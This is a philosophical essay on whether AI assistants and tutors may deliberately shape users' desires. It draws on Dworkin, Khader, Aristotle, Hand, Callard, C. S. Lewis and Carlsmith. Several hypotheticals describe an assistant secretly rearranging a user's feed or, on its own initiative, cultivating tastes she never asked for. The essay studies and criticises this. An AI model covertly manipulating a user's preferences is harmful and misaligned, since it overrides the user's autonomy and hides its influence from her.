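For Dworkin, to endorse something is to judge it valuable, which is different from wanting it. Many adults think Shakespeare's plays are important but never go to see one. The American philosopher Richard Arneson uses this distinction against Dworkin. Suppose Mara agrees that friendship is valuable but has never made it one of her aims. Pushing her into company would not violate Dworkin's endorsement constraint, because she already endorses friendship. Sládeček answers that a person can rank achievement above drinking beer on the couch without approving of anyone who forces her off the couch. That is true, and it is a reason to respect her freedom, but it does not show that she would gain nothing from being forced, as the endorsement constraint was supposed to.

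People also change their minds. A man might live as a monk from thirty to sixty with complete conviction, then come to think he wasted those years. The constraint does not settle whether his earlier or later judgment determines if the years were good for him. The problem is worse if an AI can influence the later judgment.

### Wanting what is worth wanting

Hybrid theories of well-being require both an objective good and a favourable attitude to it. Derek Parfit suggested at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that hedonists and objective-list theorists may each have seen half the truth. On this view, people benefit from having things like knowledge and mutual love while strongly wanting them. Shelly Kagan later explored the view that well-being consists in enjoying the good. Hurka finds an early version in John Stuart Mill. Jeremy Bentham had claimed that pushpin, a simple children's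 game, is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. Mill agreed that reading poetry without pleasure has little value, but thought that reading it with pleasure is much better than an equally pleasant game of pushpin.

Heathwood's case of Ira, who kept up friendships for years without caring about them, doesn't count against hybrid theories, because hybrid theorists agree that the friendships did him no good. But unlike Heathwood, they can also say that a person who wants only trivial things is missing something even when she gets them all.

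Suppose that an evening in a quartet Mara dislikes is worth 1 to her, an evening with the game she enjoys is also worth 1, and an evening in a quartet she loves is worth 10. Her assistant would not make her better off by filling her calendar with rehearsals or by leaving her alone. Nearly all the possible gain depends on her coming to love the quartet, so on a hybrid theory, changing her desires is far more useful than imposing goods on her. The endorsement constraint has a similar effect. Liberals introduced it to protect people from having values imposed on them, and it does block crude impositions, but it also gives anyone who wants to improve people a motive to try to change their judgement first.

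### When someone else has produced the endorsement

If the assistant could produce Mara's love of the quartet by hidden means, she might sincerely endorse her new life. Dworkin considered conversions of this kind in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000). He held that a change does not improve someone's life, even if she later endorses it, when the method used to produce it has weakened her ability to reflect on its merits. He had in mind both brainwashing and threats of punishment, which may frighten a person into sincere endorsement.

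Dworkin accepted some pressure. He thought parents may make a child practise the piano, because she will probably come to agree that it was good for her and will have lost little if she does not. But he required the pressure to be brief and limited enough to leave her other choices open. This follows from his view of a good life as a skilled response to one's circumstances. Sládeček quotes his doubt that a life goes better "when it has been narrowed, simplified and bowdlerized by others in advance".

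*Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) objects that these limits are arbitrary, because Dworkin concedes that later endorsement can justify paternalism but then accepts some endorsements and excludes others. It also objects that he concentrates on profound convictions, although many convictions are fairly unreflective and the law inevitably helps to shape them. The second objection seems stronger. If endorsement is required so that people judge for themselves, discounting endorsements produced by a threat or a drug is not arbitrary. But people absorb much of what they believe about the good life from their families and surroundings before they are able to judge it, so a strict version of Dworkin's test would disqualify many ordinary endorsements along with the engineered ones.

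Sládeček rejects manipulation and deceit, but he thinks even a state may influence what people endorse if someone can afterwards say that she used to endorse an activity but "in the light of new evidence, not anymore", and can regard both her old and her new choice as her own. Mara could truthfully say this if her assistant had argued with her or taken her to hear a quartet, but not if it had secretly rearranged her feed, whatever she felt about the result. On a simple hybrid theory, the secret changes would still have benefited her, because she would now have something good and love it. A hybrid theorist who disagrees has to add a condition about how she came to love it.

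### People who have learned to want little

Adaptive preferences are the hardest case for the ban, because the person's circumstances have already shaped her desires to her disadvantage. The standard illustration is Aesop's fox, who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster asked why a utilitarian should take the fox's new preference at face value. He distinguished the fox's change of mind, which the fox does not notice, from deliberately training oneself to be content with what one has. He also distinguished it from learning. The fox would probably like grapes again if the branch hung lower, whereas someone who has lived in both the city and the country and settled on one will not change her mind each time the other becomes available.

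The economist Amartya Sen applied the point to poverty. People who have learned from long deprivation to expect nothing may take pleasure in small mercies, and they will then seem to be doing reasonably well if we measure well-being by satisfied desires. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half the widowers but hardly any of the widows reported being ill or in indifferent health. He saw no reason to think the widows were healthier.

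Martha Nussbaum gives examples from India in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln for decades while men moved on to better-paid work that the owners did not offer to women, and she took this to be the way things were. In a village near Mahabubnagar, severely malnourished women with no reliable clean water did not see their situation as wrong until a government programme brought them together to discuss it, after which they began to make demands. Nussbaum does not think it is always bad for people to adapt their desires to what is possible, since most children who hope to be great singers sensibly give up the idea.

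Nussbaum's concession makes it hard to define adaptive preferences by their origin alone. The failed singer and the brick carrier have both adjusted their hopes to what they could get. To say that only one of them has suffered a loss that matters, we seem to need a view about what people should have. The philosopher Serene Khader accepts this in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She roughly defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed under conditions hostile to it, and that the person would probably not have formed under better conditions. Khader calls her approach perfectionist because the definition depends on an idea of flourishing.

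Khader keeps her idea of basic flourishing thin so that people from many cultures could agree on it, and she insists on working with the people concerned. A development worker who suspects an adaptive preference has a reason to start a conversation, and may learn from it that the suspicion was wrong. A woman who eats last and least may think that she deserves no more, or she may be keeping the peace with a violent husband. In the second case, nothing is wrong with her desires, and she needs a way out of her situation. Because Khader's definition covers basic needs such as food, health and safety, it supports cultivating desires in general less than it may seem to. A comfortable adult who has stopped playing the violin, for example, has not lost her basic flourishing.

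### Whether the label is an insult

Critics object that calling people's preferences adaptive insults them by treating them as dupes who do not know what they want. Uma Narayan argued in *Minds of Their Own* (2002) that women who accept restrictive customs are often bargaining under constraint. They may dislike parts of a custom such as veiling, value other parts, and know exactly what they would lose by refusing. Elizabeth Barnes raised a related problem in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009). Many disabled people say they are content to be disabled, and others dismiss this as adaptation. But the dismissal assumes that disability is bad for them, when their testimony should count as evidence about whether it is.

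Khader replies that her definition does not imply a lack of rationality or autonomy. A preference may be a sensible response to terrible options and still be one that nobody should have to form. Nussbaum replies that refusing to question such preferences is not respectful either, because it leaves in place the conditions that produced them. Both replies have force, but neither fully answers Barnes, because careful conversation will not correct an outsider's mistaken view of flourishing unless she is willing to give it up.

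These replies also depend on someone talking to the person. An AI system that sorted millions of users, without telling them, into those whose wants it marked as trustworthy and those whose wants it marked as adaptive would have none of Khader's safeguards, and the critics' description would fit it.

### Whether faithful service is neutral

Some defenders of the ban would conclude that an assistant should serve people's preferences as it finds them, since this at least takes no side. Sládeček describes a tradition in which girls who want higher education or a profession of their own choosing face heavy obstacles, such as estrangement from their families or expulsion from the community. Some of the girls come to endorse the tradition without any physical coercion. If one of these girls and a girl from elsewhere with the same school results each had an AI assistant, the girl from elsewhere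 might ask for help choosing a university course, while the girl from the traditional community might ask for recipes and a cheap sewing machine. Both assistants would do exactly what the girls asked.

Neither assistant has acted on a contested view of the good life, so both are neutral as political philosophers usually use the word, but their effects are not neutral. The obstacles in one girl's childhood limited what she asks for, and her assistant now helps her live within those limits. A defender of the ban can reply that the assistant did not create the obstacles and should not judge her requests. This is a fair defence of an assistant that only answers questions, but it is weaker for one that predicts what she will want from what girls like her have chosen. Such an assistant will seldom mention a scholarship, because few of those girls applied for one, and so the assistant becomes one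 of the circumstances to which she adapts.

The assistant could tell her about the scholarship without trying to change what she wants. Sládeček thinks that even a state may go further, by widening the girls' options, pointing out the attractions of other ways of life and criticising the tradition. He objects to penalising girls who know the alternatives and still choose the traditional role. But a girl who chose differently would still face punishment under the tradition. An assistant that improved her desires by persuading her to want a university education might therefore make her life worse, if she were then expelled and it could do nothing to help.

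## Moral education as a model for AI

Many people who would object to an AI assistant improving an adult's desires would also disapprove of parents who never tried to improve their child's. Parents make a boy share his toys before he sees the point, and hope he will come to want to. If they are right to do this, deliberately shaping someone's desires is not wrong in itself, and defenders of the ban have to explain why an AI may not do it too. *Constructive Alignment* uses this precedent, tracing deliberate preference shaping back to Aristotle's view that moral education should train desire through habit. It adds that, in democratic theory, institutions are still responsible for developing values such as fairness and tolerance.

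### Learning to enjoy acting well

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that intellectual virtue comes mainly from teaching and moral virtue from habit. A stone will never learn to rise, however often someone throws it upwards, but people can acquire habits that nature has not given them. They become just by doing just acts, much as harpists learn by playing the harp. As Denise Vigani explains in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, Aristotle also distinguishes the virtuous person from the merely continent one, who does the right thing but has to overcome a desire not to. A boy who shares his toys reluctantly is at best continent, so his moral education is not finished until he wants to share.

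It is not obvious how repeating an act could make a boy want to do it. Myles Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, argues that practice is also a way of finding something out. When the boy's father tells him that sharing is just, he takes it on trust. By sharing under his father's guidance, he comes to enjoy it for what it is, and so learns for himself that his father was right. Aristotle calls this knowledge "the that". The boy still needs reflection and teaching to learn why sharing is just, which Aristotle calls "the because". Burnyeat thinks that Aristotle meant his lectures for people who already enjoyed acting well and wanted to understand it better.

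This account has two weak points. The first is that good acts are not always pleasant. A child who loves sweets may not enjoy giving half of them away, and Aristotle admits that brave acts are often painful even for brave people. Parents therefore add praise and shame, which can teach a child to want praise. The second is that enjoyment is poor evidence of value. A boy who grows up among bullies may come to enjoy bullying by the same process. On Burnyeat's reading, Aristotle would say that only noble acts are pleasant by nature, but the boy cannot tell this from his own pleasure. Habituation can therefore explain how pupils come to love the good when their teacher is right about it, but it does not protect them when the teacher is wrong.

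### Reason by way of habit

In *Reason and Habit* (1974), the British philosopher of education R. S. Peters described a further difficulty, which he called the paradox of moral education. Moral education aims at an adult who thinks for herself, but it begins with habits that other people chose for her before she could judge them. As Peters put it, children have to enter "the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Harðarson (2021), in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection*, notes that although the paradox is not a logical contradiction, it is a real problem for Aristotelians because Aristotle never explained in detail how habits lead to autonomy.

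Harðarson finds an answer in John Locke. Locke held that people act on whatever makes them most uneasy at the time, which may not be what they judge best. A drunkard can see that he is losing his health and money, but in the evening he misses his companions and his drink, and he goes to the tavern. He is free in the sense that he does what he wills, but he lacks what Locke counted as a second perfection, in which a person's will follows her own deliberation. To gain it, she must be able to hold back a desire while she examines it, and her conclusion must then make her uneasy enough to act on it. Locke thought that both abilities need training. He held that a child who never learns to submit to other people's reason will hardly submit to her own when she has it, and that children should study mathematics mainly to become reasonable rather than to become mathematicians.

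This partly answers Peters, because it singles out habits that help a person question her other habits. Someone who has learned to stop and think can question anything her parents taught her, including their reasons for teaching it. But Locke also wanted parents to instil a love of praise "by all Arts imaginable", and some commentators have called his programme authoritarian. Harðarson replies that Locke wanted to control children in order to make them free. Even so, Locke's advice about praise looks risky for an AI tutor, which can praise a child every few seconds without tiring. A child who has learned to work for the tutor's praise may find it harder to disagree with the tutor.

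Vigani denies that there is a paradox. She argues that it depends on treating habituation as mindless drill, which Aristotle did not do. If drill were enough, children would need only enforcers, but Aristotle says they need teachers, and he expects habituation to continue alongside teaching into adulthood. Vigani's main example is the habit of saying "please" and "thank you", which parents instil before a child starts school. When a parent asks "What do you say?", the child has to notice for herself that somebody has just done something for her. Vigani also cites the psychologist Wendy Wood's finding that the rewards that build habits best are often part of the activity itself. If so, a reading app that rewards children with points may be using a weak reward as well as teaching them to want points.

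On Vigani's reading, the child's reason develops along with her habits, so nobody has to explain how it could suddenly appear at the end. Part of Peters's worry remains, because the child did not choose which habits to acquire. The adults who chose them need a justification that distinguishes education from indoctrination.

### Teaching and indoctrination

The philosopher of education Michael Hand, in *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, defines indoctrination as getting people to hold beliefs on some basis other than relevant evidence and argument. He argues that teachers can avoid this if they sort moral standards into three groups. Some standards are justified, because there is a decisive reason to accept them, as with keeping promises. Some are unjustified, because there is a decisive reason to reject them, as with the prohibition on homosexual acts. Others are controversial,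 because the arguments are inconclusive, as with not eating meat. Teachers may try to persuade pupils to accept clearly justified standards and reject clearly unjustified ones, provided they use good arguments. On controversial standards, they should explain both sides and let pupils decide.

Hand defines indoctrination by the result of the teaching, while his critic John White prefers to define it by the teacher's intention to stop pupils from reflecting. In *Moral education and indoctrination* (2018), Hand replies that accidentally preventing people from thinking for themselves is just as bad as doing so deliberately. Beliefs that people hold without reasons are hard to correct, because counter-evidence has little effect on them. Hand's definition is easier to apply to AI, because we can find out whether a language model's pupils can give reasons for their beliefs without establishing whether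 the model has intentions.

Hand thinks a core of morality passes his test. People are roughly equal in strength and intelligence, care less about strangers than about themselves and their families, and compete for limited resources. They therefore tend to fall into conflict unless nearly everyone accepts rules against killing, stealing and lying, and duties to be fair, keep promises and help those in need. Parents and teachers can give children this argument, and so can teach these rules as justified without manipulating anyone.

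But Hand's argument does not cover most of what the case for cultivation needs. According to Ferkany (2018), in *Review of A Theory of Moral Education*, Hand separates moral standards, which we want everyone to follow or face some penalty, from standards that a person adopts because she thinks them integral to a life worth living. The need for cooperation supports the rule against stealing but does not show that music or learning is worth wanting. An AI tutor could use Hand's argument to teach honesty, but it would need a different, decisive argument to teach a love of music as something every child ought to have.

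Hand's definition also has a gap. Ferkany points out that Hand applies "indoctrination" only to beliefs, so shaping a pupil's desires by non-rational means apparently does not count. By this definition, Mara's assistant could secretly alter her feed until she wanted to play the violin again without indoctrinating her, as long as her beliefs stayed the same. Ferkany's own objection is the Aristotelian one that someone who likes the wrong things may be unable to feel the force of reasons for the right ones, so rational teaching depends on earlier non-rational training. He suggests that some indoctrination may be unavoidable, and that the task is to identify the kinds that abuse a teacher's power.

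Hand offers a partial answer. He says that training pupils' feelings is defensible only if the pupils also inquire into the justification for it. An AI that followed this rule could encourage a taste only if it also gave the person its reasons and let her examine them, which would rule out the secret changes to Mara's feed.

The rule depends on teachers judging correctly which questions are settled. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020), a reply to Hand, accepts that teachers can pass on moral beliefs without indoctrination, but warns that in practice they will sometimes mistake a controversial standard for an uncontroversial one. Hand's example supports the warning, since many teachers of earlier generations would have been sure that the prohibition on homosexual acts was justified. An AI tutor that made this kind of mistake could mislead students in every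 school that uses it, not just one teacher's classes.

### Adults who are trying to want something

Adults, unlike children, can choose their own education, and this changes what teachers may do. Agnes Callard's *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017) compares three models of what happens to university students. In the parental model, teachers understand the value of the education and students need not. Callard thinks this suits small children but is disrespectful to university students. A professor may know more than her students about what makes lives good in general, but she has no authority to work out the meaning of their lives for them.

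In the consumer model, students already know what they want and pay the university to supply it. Callard objects that good consumers know what they need before they shop, whereas students go to university partly to find out what is worth wanting. An assistant that only serves existing preferences treats its user much as the consumer model treats students.

Callard's third model is aspiration, in which a person works towards a value that she does not yet fully grasp. In self-cultivation, by contrast, a person changes herself to serve a value she already has. Callard gave up vegetarianism, for example, because she valued being a good guest and her relatives in Hungary cooked meat. But when she decided as a student to study classics, she could not see what was good in that life clearly enough to say what it was, and she spent years on translation and Greek prose composition trying to learn to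 appreciate it. She also imagines Bill, who has never liked classical music. He takes a class, listens to one piece every night and buys a subscription to the symphony. He does not expect this to relax him or to impress anyone. If he said that he was doing it for the value of music, this would sound hollow, because he cannot yet hear what is valuable in it.

Stuart Russell saw no rational basis for Harriet, his standard human, to choose to change her preferences. Callard offers one in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), arguing that a person can act for a reason while knowing that she grasps it badly and needs to grasp it better. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) says that such a reason has one aspect that appeals to the person now and another that she will fully understand only later. Bill might go to his first concert because the class is enjoyable and a friend admires the composer,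 while suspecting that these aren't the only reasons to go.

A sceptic will say that either Bill already values music enough to explain his efforts, or the change merely happens to him. Perhaps he pursues music only because he wants to be well-rounded. Callard answers that this wish does not explain why he settles on music rather than, say, dating, unless he chooses at random or gradually comes to see what is good about music. The sceptic could still count that gradual discovery as ordinary learning. The dispute about AI may not depend on who is right, as long as people do pursue values they only half understand and can do so for reasons.

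### Helping someone who has begun

Aspirants need other people. Callard says that parents, teachers and lovers can transform someone, but usually only if she takes part, and that they assist her activity rather than replace it. The best teacher Callard ever had would listen to her, stare, and say, "Another sentence." Callard would panic and then find that she had one. The teacher demanded more than Callard thought she could give, but Callard came up with the sentence herself.

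Suppose Mara has never cared for poetry, but a friend loves it and she begins to suspect she is missing something. She asks her AI assistant to help. It could choose poems that suit a beginner, explain what a good reader would notice, tell her when she is being lazy, and remind her of the plan on evenings when she would rather play her game. This is deliberate preference shaping, and a total ban would forbid it. But by Callard's test, Mara is making the change herself, because she is responding to what she takes to be a reason for it.

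Now suppose that she has shown no interest in poetry, and the assistant decides on its own that she should become a reader of it. It could show her the same poems in the same order and get the same result. But this time she could not explain the change as a response to any reason of hers, so it would be something that had happened to her.

The first contact with something new falls between these cases. Many of Callard's philosophy students had never heard of the subject before they arrived, so they cannot have come looking for it. She thinks universities make this first contact possible by offering many subjects, along with sport, politics and romance, to people who have some leisure to explore. Professors help a student who chooses to devote herself to their subjects to go further in them, but they do not act as substitute parents. An assistant could similarly mention poetry among other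 things Mara might try. But it starts to choose for her if it can predict which of twenty suggestions will catch her interest and offers only that one.

Aspiration therefore allows an AI to do a great deal for people who have begun to want something better, but gives it no authority over someone who is content as she is.

### What entitles parents and teachers

Parents and teachers are entitled to shape a child's desires for several reasons. The child is too immature to choose her own upbringing, so somebody has to choose it for her. Teachers answer to parents and head teachers, and parents answer, in extreme cases, to the courts. Both are supposed to prepare her to manage without them. She also learns from many people, who disagree with one another. When she is older, she can reject what her parents and teachers taught her, as teenagers often do.

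In the first case, a school gives nine-year-old Tomas an AI tutor. He is as immature with the tutor as with anyone else, so somebody may decide what he should learn to care about. Callard quotes Harry Brighouse's argument that anyone who makes children sit in a building for seven hours a day has already accepted that adults know better. But those adults are Tomas's parents and teachers, and the tutor can act only on their behalf. It might therefore encourage him to read and to tell the truth, but it could not decide by itself to make him devout.

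Accountability is harder to secure, because no teacher can read everything a tutor tells thirty children. The school would need at least a clear statement of what the tutor is meant to instil and the power to change it. The child's independence is also a problem. A human teacher usually teaches a class for only a year, but the same software might stay with Tomas until he is eighteen, and a company that sells subscriptions has little reason to make its product unnecessary. One way to check his independence would be to see whether he still reads when the tutor is off.

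If the same model also teaches Tomas his other subjects and teaches all his friends, he will not really have many teachers, because his lessons and his friends will pass on the same blind spots. Human teachers and rival systems would help. As for rejecting the lesson, a teenager who rebels against his parents knows roughly what they stand for. Tomas would be in a similar position if the tutor kept a record of the tastes and habits it had tried to give him and he could read it when he was older. A tutor that met these conditions could fairly be said to do a small part of what parents and teachers do.

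Mara's assistant is in a different position from a child's teacher because Mara is not immature. Aristotle thought habituation should continue in adulthood, but it does not follow that other adults may manage it as they would a child's. Callard calls aspirants needy and vulnerable but insists that they are not childish, since it takes courage to admit that one does not yet see what is worth wanting. An adult's request for help has to provide the justification for guidance that immaturity provides in a child's case.

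Mara can hold her assistant to account herself, which Tomas cannot do, but only if it tells her what it is trying to change. She may reasonably rely on it for her calendar for the rest of her life, but that doesn't make it reasonable to rely on it to decide what she should care about. An assistant that helps her come to care about poetry should leave her better able to choose poems without it. She might also consult several assistants. *AI as IA* (2025), which discusses using AI to augment human intelligence, asks whether people will use different advisors for different goals, as they now use different experts, and perhaps a moral advisor to help them balance the advice. If everyone used the same moral advisor, much of the benefit of having several advisors would be lost. Mara can switch her assistant off more easily than a child can leave school, but she is less likely to do so if it has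 already changed the standards by which she judges it.

### Machines as moral teachers

Philosophers proposed AI moral teachers before most people had used a chatbot. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) starts from Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. The proposed advisor would share these qualities but, unlike Firth's observer, would also take account of the user's own principles and values. The user would state her values, and the advisor would use its far greater capacity to process information to work out what follows from them. If she cares about animal suffering, for example, it could tell her which of two dinners probably causes less of it.

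This advisor helps a person reason from the values she has and does not try to give her new ones. In Callard's terms, it serves self-cultivation. It could still affect her desires indirectly, because someone who follows its advice for years may come to enjoy living that way, as Aristotle would expect. *AI as IA* adds that an advisor need not monitor its user's brain states, although the proposals the paper describes involve doing so. A machine that could tell when Mara was tired or upset could also choose to advise her when she was least likely to argue.

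Giubilini and Savulescu argue that their advisor would respect people's moral autonomy and even enhance it. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, thinks that the main AI proposals disregard autonomy, and that AI could improve people more than human teaching does only if it made them better at deciding for themselves. The objection is fair if users simply obey the advisor's verdict, but weaker if they check its reasoning. This difference matters because a chatbot's advice can sway people's moral judgements even without a justification, as experiments have found.

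*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) proposes a machine that would improve users' moral thinking through questions and dialogue. Lara and Deckers prefer this to making people more moral with biotechnology, an approach they consider dangerous. A researcher quoted in the magazine Nautilus said that nobody had yet developed the assistant commercially, but that some companies had contacted Lara about it. Today anyone can ask an ordinary chatbot to question them in this way.

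A Socratic assistant is meant to improve how a person thinks and leave the conclusions to her. Her desires may change as a result. The assistant is not supposed to choose the new ones, but the Socratic method does not prevent it from doing so. Hand recommends that teachers sometimes create what Laurance Splitter calls "the illusion of unsettlement", in which a question feels open to the pupils although the teacher knows the answer. This is a good way to teach children why stealing is wrong, but an assistant could use the same technique to lead an adult to a contested view of the good life, and she might think she had reached it alone. One cannot tell whether a Socratic assistant shapes desires without knowing whether its developers gave it a conclusion to reach.

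More recent work uses existing language models. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) evaluates how well they perform as moral assistants. This measures competence, but a competent assistant might either shape people's desires or only help them reason.

*The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) goes further than the philosophers' proposals. It compares several personas that a model could adopt when giving moral help, using a sample of 360. The Socratic persona scored higher on one measure but was uneven across kinds of help, with a balance coefficient of 0.773. The paper therefore recommends a "Virtue Exemplar", a persona that demonstrates good character, as the default, with a weight of 60 per cent. When a user explicitly asks to explore her values, the model should become Socratic temporarily, then return to the exemplar so that she is less likely to feel emotionally disconnected from the model.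 The stated aim is "elevation", which includes showing users their blind spots and promoting higher moral reasoning.

Of these proposals, the exemplar comes closest to cultivation. People often want to become like those they admire, and Hand counts modelling good conduct as a method of moral formation, his term for cultivating children's moral intentions, feelings and habits. Parents set an example for their children without asking permission, and a tutor for Tomas could reasonably do the same. For adults, Callard's account suggests the opposite default, in which the assistant starts with questions and becomes an exemplar only for a user who has said she wants to be braver or kinder and does not yet know how.

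## Whether objective value separates teaching from conditioning

A tutor that sets Tomas a good example may use much the same methods as one that trains him to want whatever its owner sells. Both can praise him, tell him stories and repeat themselves every day. Conditioning produces a desire without working through the person's own grasp of reasons, and some early moral education does the same. In *The Abolition of Man*, the literary scholar C. S. Lewis (1944) thought that teachers differ from conditioners in the values they pass on rather than in their methods. A teacher passes on values that he did not invent and that bind him as much as his pupil. If Lewis is right, people can legitimately shape someone's values only if moral realism is true.

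### Old birds and poultry-keepers

Lewis starts with a school English textbook by two writers he calls Gaius and Titius. They retell the story of Coleridge hearing one tourist call a waterfall sublime and another call it pretty. Coleridge agreed with the first and was disgusted by the second. Gaius and Titius comment that the man who said "sublime" was really describing his own feelings. Lewis objects that in that case Coleridge would have had nothing to agree with. He also worries about the schoolboy who reads the passage. The boy thinks he is doing his English homework, but he picks up the assumption that value judgements only report feelings, and years later it will make him take one side in a controversy he has never recognised as one.

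Lewis argues that until modern times everyone believed that things could deserve the responses people have to them. He finds this belief in Plato, Aristotle, Hinduism, Judaism, Christianity and Chinese thought, and uses the Chinese word *Tao*, "the Way", for all its forms. They share "the doctrine of objective value", the view that some attitudes are true to the kind of thing the universe is and others are false to it. Lewis admits, for example, that he does not enjoy the company of small children. Because he accepts the *Tao*, he counts this as a defect in himself, like being tone deaf.

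Teachers who accept the Tao try to train responses that are right whether or not anyone has them. Teachers who reject it can either remove sentiments or encourage the useful ones. Lewis's example is a Roman father who tells his son that it is "a sweet and seemly thing to die for his country". The father believes this, and is giving the boy the best he has. Gaius and Titius cannot believe it. If they taught it anyway, because the rest of us are safer when young men feel that way, they would be giving the boy a feeling that they think is worthless to him and that may kill him. Lewis compares the father's kind of teaching to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the other kind to a poultry-keeper's treatment of chickens, "for purposes of which the birds know nothing".

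Lewis does not object to shaping feelings by habit. He would rather play cards with a sceptic about ethics who was raised to believe that gentlemen do not cheat than with a moral philosopher who grew up among card sharps. So if conditioning is defined by its methods, the Roman father may be conditioning his son. Lewis calls it teaching because of where the value comes from and why the father passes it on.

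### The power to choose everyone's values

In his last lecture, Lewis imagines that science can reliably shape people's values. He argues that what people call man's power over nature is always a power that some people have over others, and that earlier generations have over later ones. If one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it liked, through eugenics and "a perfect applied psychology", everyone born afterwards would have to live with its choices. A few hundred people, whom Lewis calls the Conditioners, might make those choices for billions.

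Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no turn for poetry, and Lewis is thankful that real mothers, nurses and children were too stubborn for most such educational schemes to work. The Conditioners' schemes would work. The Conditioners would also have stopped believing in the Tao, and would see conscience as something they manufacture. They could not appeal to duty to decide which conscience to produce, because they would also be deciding whether people should keep a sense of duty. They would be left with whatever they happened to want, which depends on things like heredity, digestion and the weather. Lewis does not assume that they would be cruel, but he thinks it would be a matter of luck whether their kinder impulses won.

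Lewis concludes that only the Tao can bind rulers and ruled alike, and that without a belief in objective value people cannot conceive of "a rule which is not tyranny". On this view, shaping people's desires is domination unless objective value makes it legitimate. A company whose assistant cultivated its users' desires would be conditioning them unless it was passing on values that it believed also bound the company itself.

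Lewis says that this belief is necessary, but it may not be enough. His essay *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* attacks the idea that the state should cure criminals instead of giving them what they deserve. He warns that a tyranny "sincerely exercised for the good of its victims may be the most oppressive". A robber baron may eventually be satisfied with what he has stolen, Lewis argues, but people who torment us for our own good never stop, because their consciences approve. To "cure" people against their will of something they don't regard as a disease is, in his view, to class them with infants and domestic animals. His argument gives little support to using AI to remake unwilling adults, even if the values it instilled were true.

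### If there is no Tao

In his 2024 essay *On the abolition of man*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares Lewis's Conditioners to the people who may soon build very powerful AI, many of whom are anti-realists. They would be choosing the values of AI systems and perhaps of later generations. Carlsmith leans towards anti-realism, but he concedes that if there is an objective standard, a teacher who follows it has an authority that an anti-realist finds hard to match, because the teacher is asking the pupil to recognise something beyond the teacher's own will. He also concedes that anti-realists have trouble explaining how moral argument differs from conditioning.

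Carlsmith illustrates the second concession with an agent that cares only about paperclips. An anti-realist can show this agent how to get more of them. But if she wants it to care about happiness, and nothing it already values supports the change, there is no moral fact for them to discover together. She seems only to be making its mind more like hers. She could resolve to influence others only in ways they would endorse, but a small child has no settled view about whether compassion is a virtue. Carlsmith describes the child as somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent. He thinks adults are partly clay too, because friends, art and arguments keep changing what they want.

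He argues that none of this supports realism. The claim "Unless realism is true, all influence is tyranny" gives people a reason to fear that realism is false, but no evidence that it is true. If realism is false, believing it does not free anyone, and tyrants who wrongly think themselves legitimate are less likely to notice what they are doing.

This is a little unfair to Lewis, who grants in his second lecture that the true doctrine might be one "which if we accept we die", and argues for the Tao separately. He points out that "this will preserve society" gives nobody a reason to act unless society ought to be preserved. People who reject traditional morality for the sake of posterity have therefore kept one piece of it, and cannot explain why they threw away the rest. But this shows at most that anyone who values anything must start from some value she cannot derive from facts, and an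 anti-realist can start from her own commitments.

Carlsmith says much the same about the Conditioners. If they could make everyone love cruelty instead of joy, they could still refuse, because they love joy and do not want a crueller world. Lewis would object that they are relying on their love of joy to decide whether that love is worth keeping. Carlsmith answers that an anti-realist always has to judge by values she has, and that she still has them when she gains the power to change them. That seems right about Conditioners who care about joy. It does not help people whose Conditioners care about something else, but realism would not protect them either, because the Conditioners could ignore them even if they said truly that the Conditioners were mistaken.

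### Alice and Bob

Carlsmith also says Lewis fails to distinguish creating a person who has certain values from altering someone who already has others. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who will care only about paperclips. You can divert it to a button that will instead create Bob, who will love joy and beauty and be glad to exist. If you do, you have decided what the new person will value, but Bob had no earlier values for you to override, and there is no Alice to object. Breaking into Alice's house while she slept and altering her brain until she cared about joy would be very different.

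Carlsmith thinks Bob is as free as anyone, even though you chose him knowing what he would do. Bob can deliberate for as long as he likes, nobody is threatening him, and he chooses joy because he loves it. This is compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if earlier causes explain it. All our values have causes, and Carlsmith thinks it makes no difference to Bob's freedom that one of the causes was another person's decision. Carlsmith does not conclude that creators may do as they please, because a dictator who filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself could still be a tyrant.

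The creation case does not justify an AI in improving its users, because its users already exist. Mara, like Alice, has a life and a view about how she spends her evenings, and an assistant that secretly changed her desires would be doing slowly what the intruder does overnight. Tomas is a harder case because at nine he exists but many of his adult values do not, and somebody has to help form them. It would be dangerous to extend this reasoning to adults because they too are partly unformed. Carlsmith says he would not want paperclip-lovers to decide that he was still a child and raise him to love paperclips.

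For people who already exist, Carlsmith relies on familiar norms about whether a person consents to the influence, understands what she is getting into and is free to leave, and about how the influence reaches her. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. He doubts that realism makes much difference here. Even if there were true values, it would be wrong to forcibly rewire people until they accepted them, just as Christians can believe their religion is true without endorsing inquisitions.

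Carlsmith allows an exception. In his example, a Nazi is about to kill five children, and you can stop him only with a dart containing a drug that will permanently make him kind. He thinks you may shoot, because the man is about to commit murder and you would have been entitled to kill him. A difference in values would not be enough by itself, so you could not use the dart on a law-abiding neighbour who stacks paperclips in her back yard, or on Mara, whose game threatens nobody.

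### Four Roman fathers

Lewis's contrast between the father and the poultry-keeper depends both on whether a value is real and on whether the teacher believes in it. Varying these separately gives four versions of the Roman father, all of whom say the same words to their sons.

| | The father believes it | The father does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **Dying for one's country is good** | He passes on a real value that he shares. | He passes on a real value, but only because the army needs recruits. |
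| **Dying for one's country is not good** | He passes on a mistake that he shares. | He passes on what he rightly thinks is nonsense, because the army needs recruits. |

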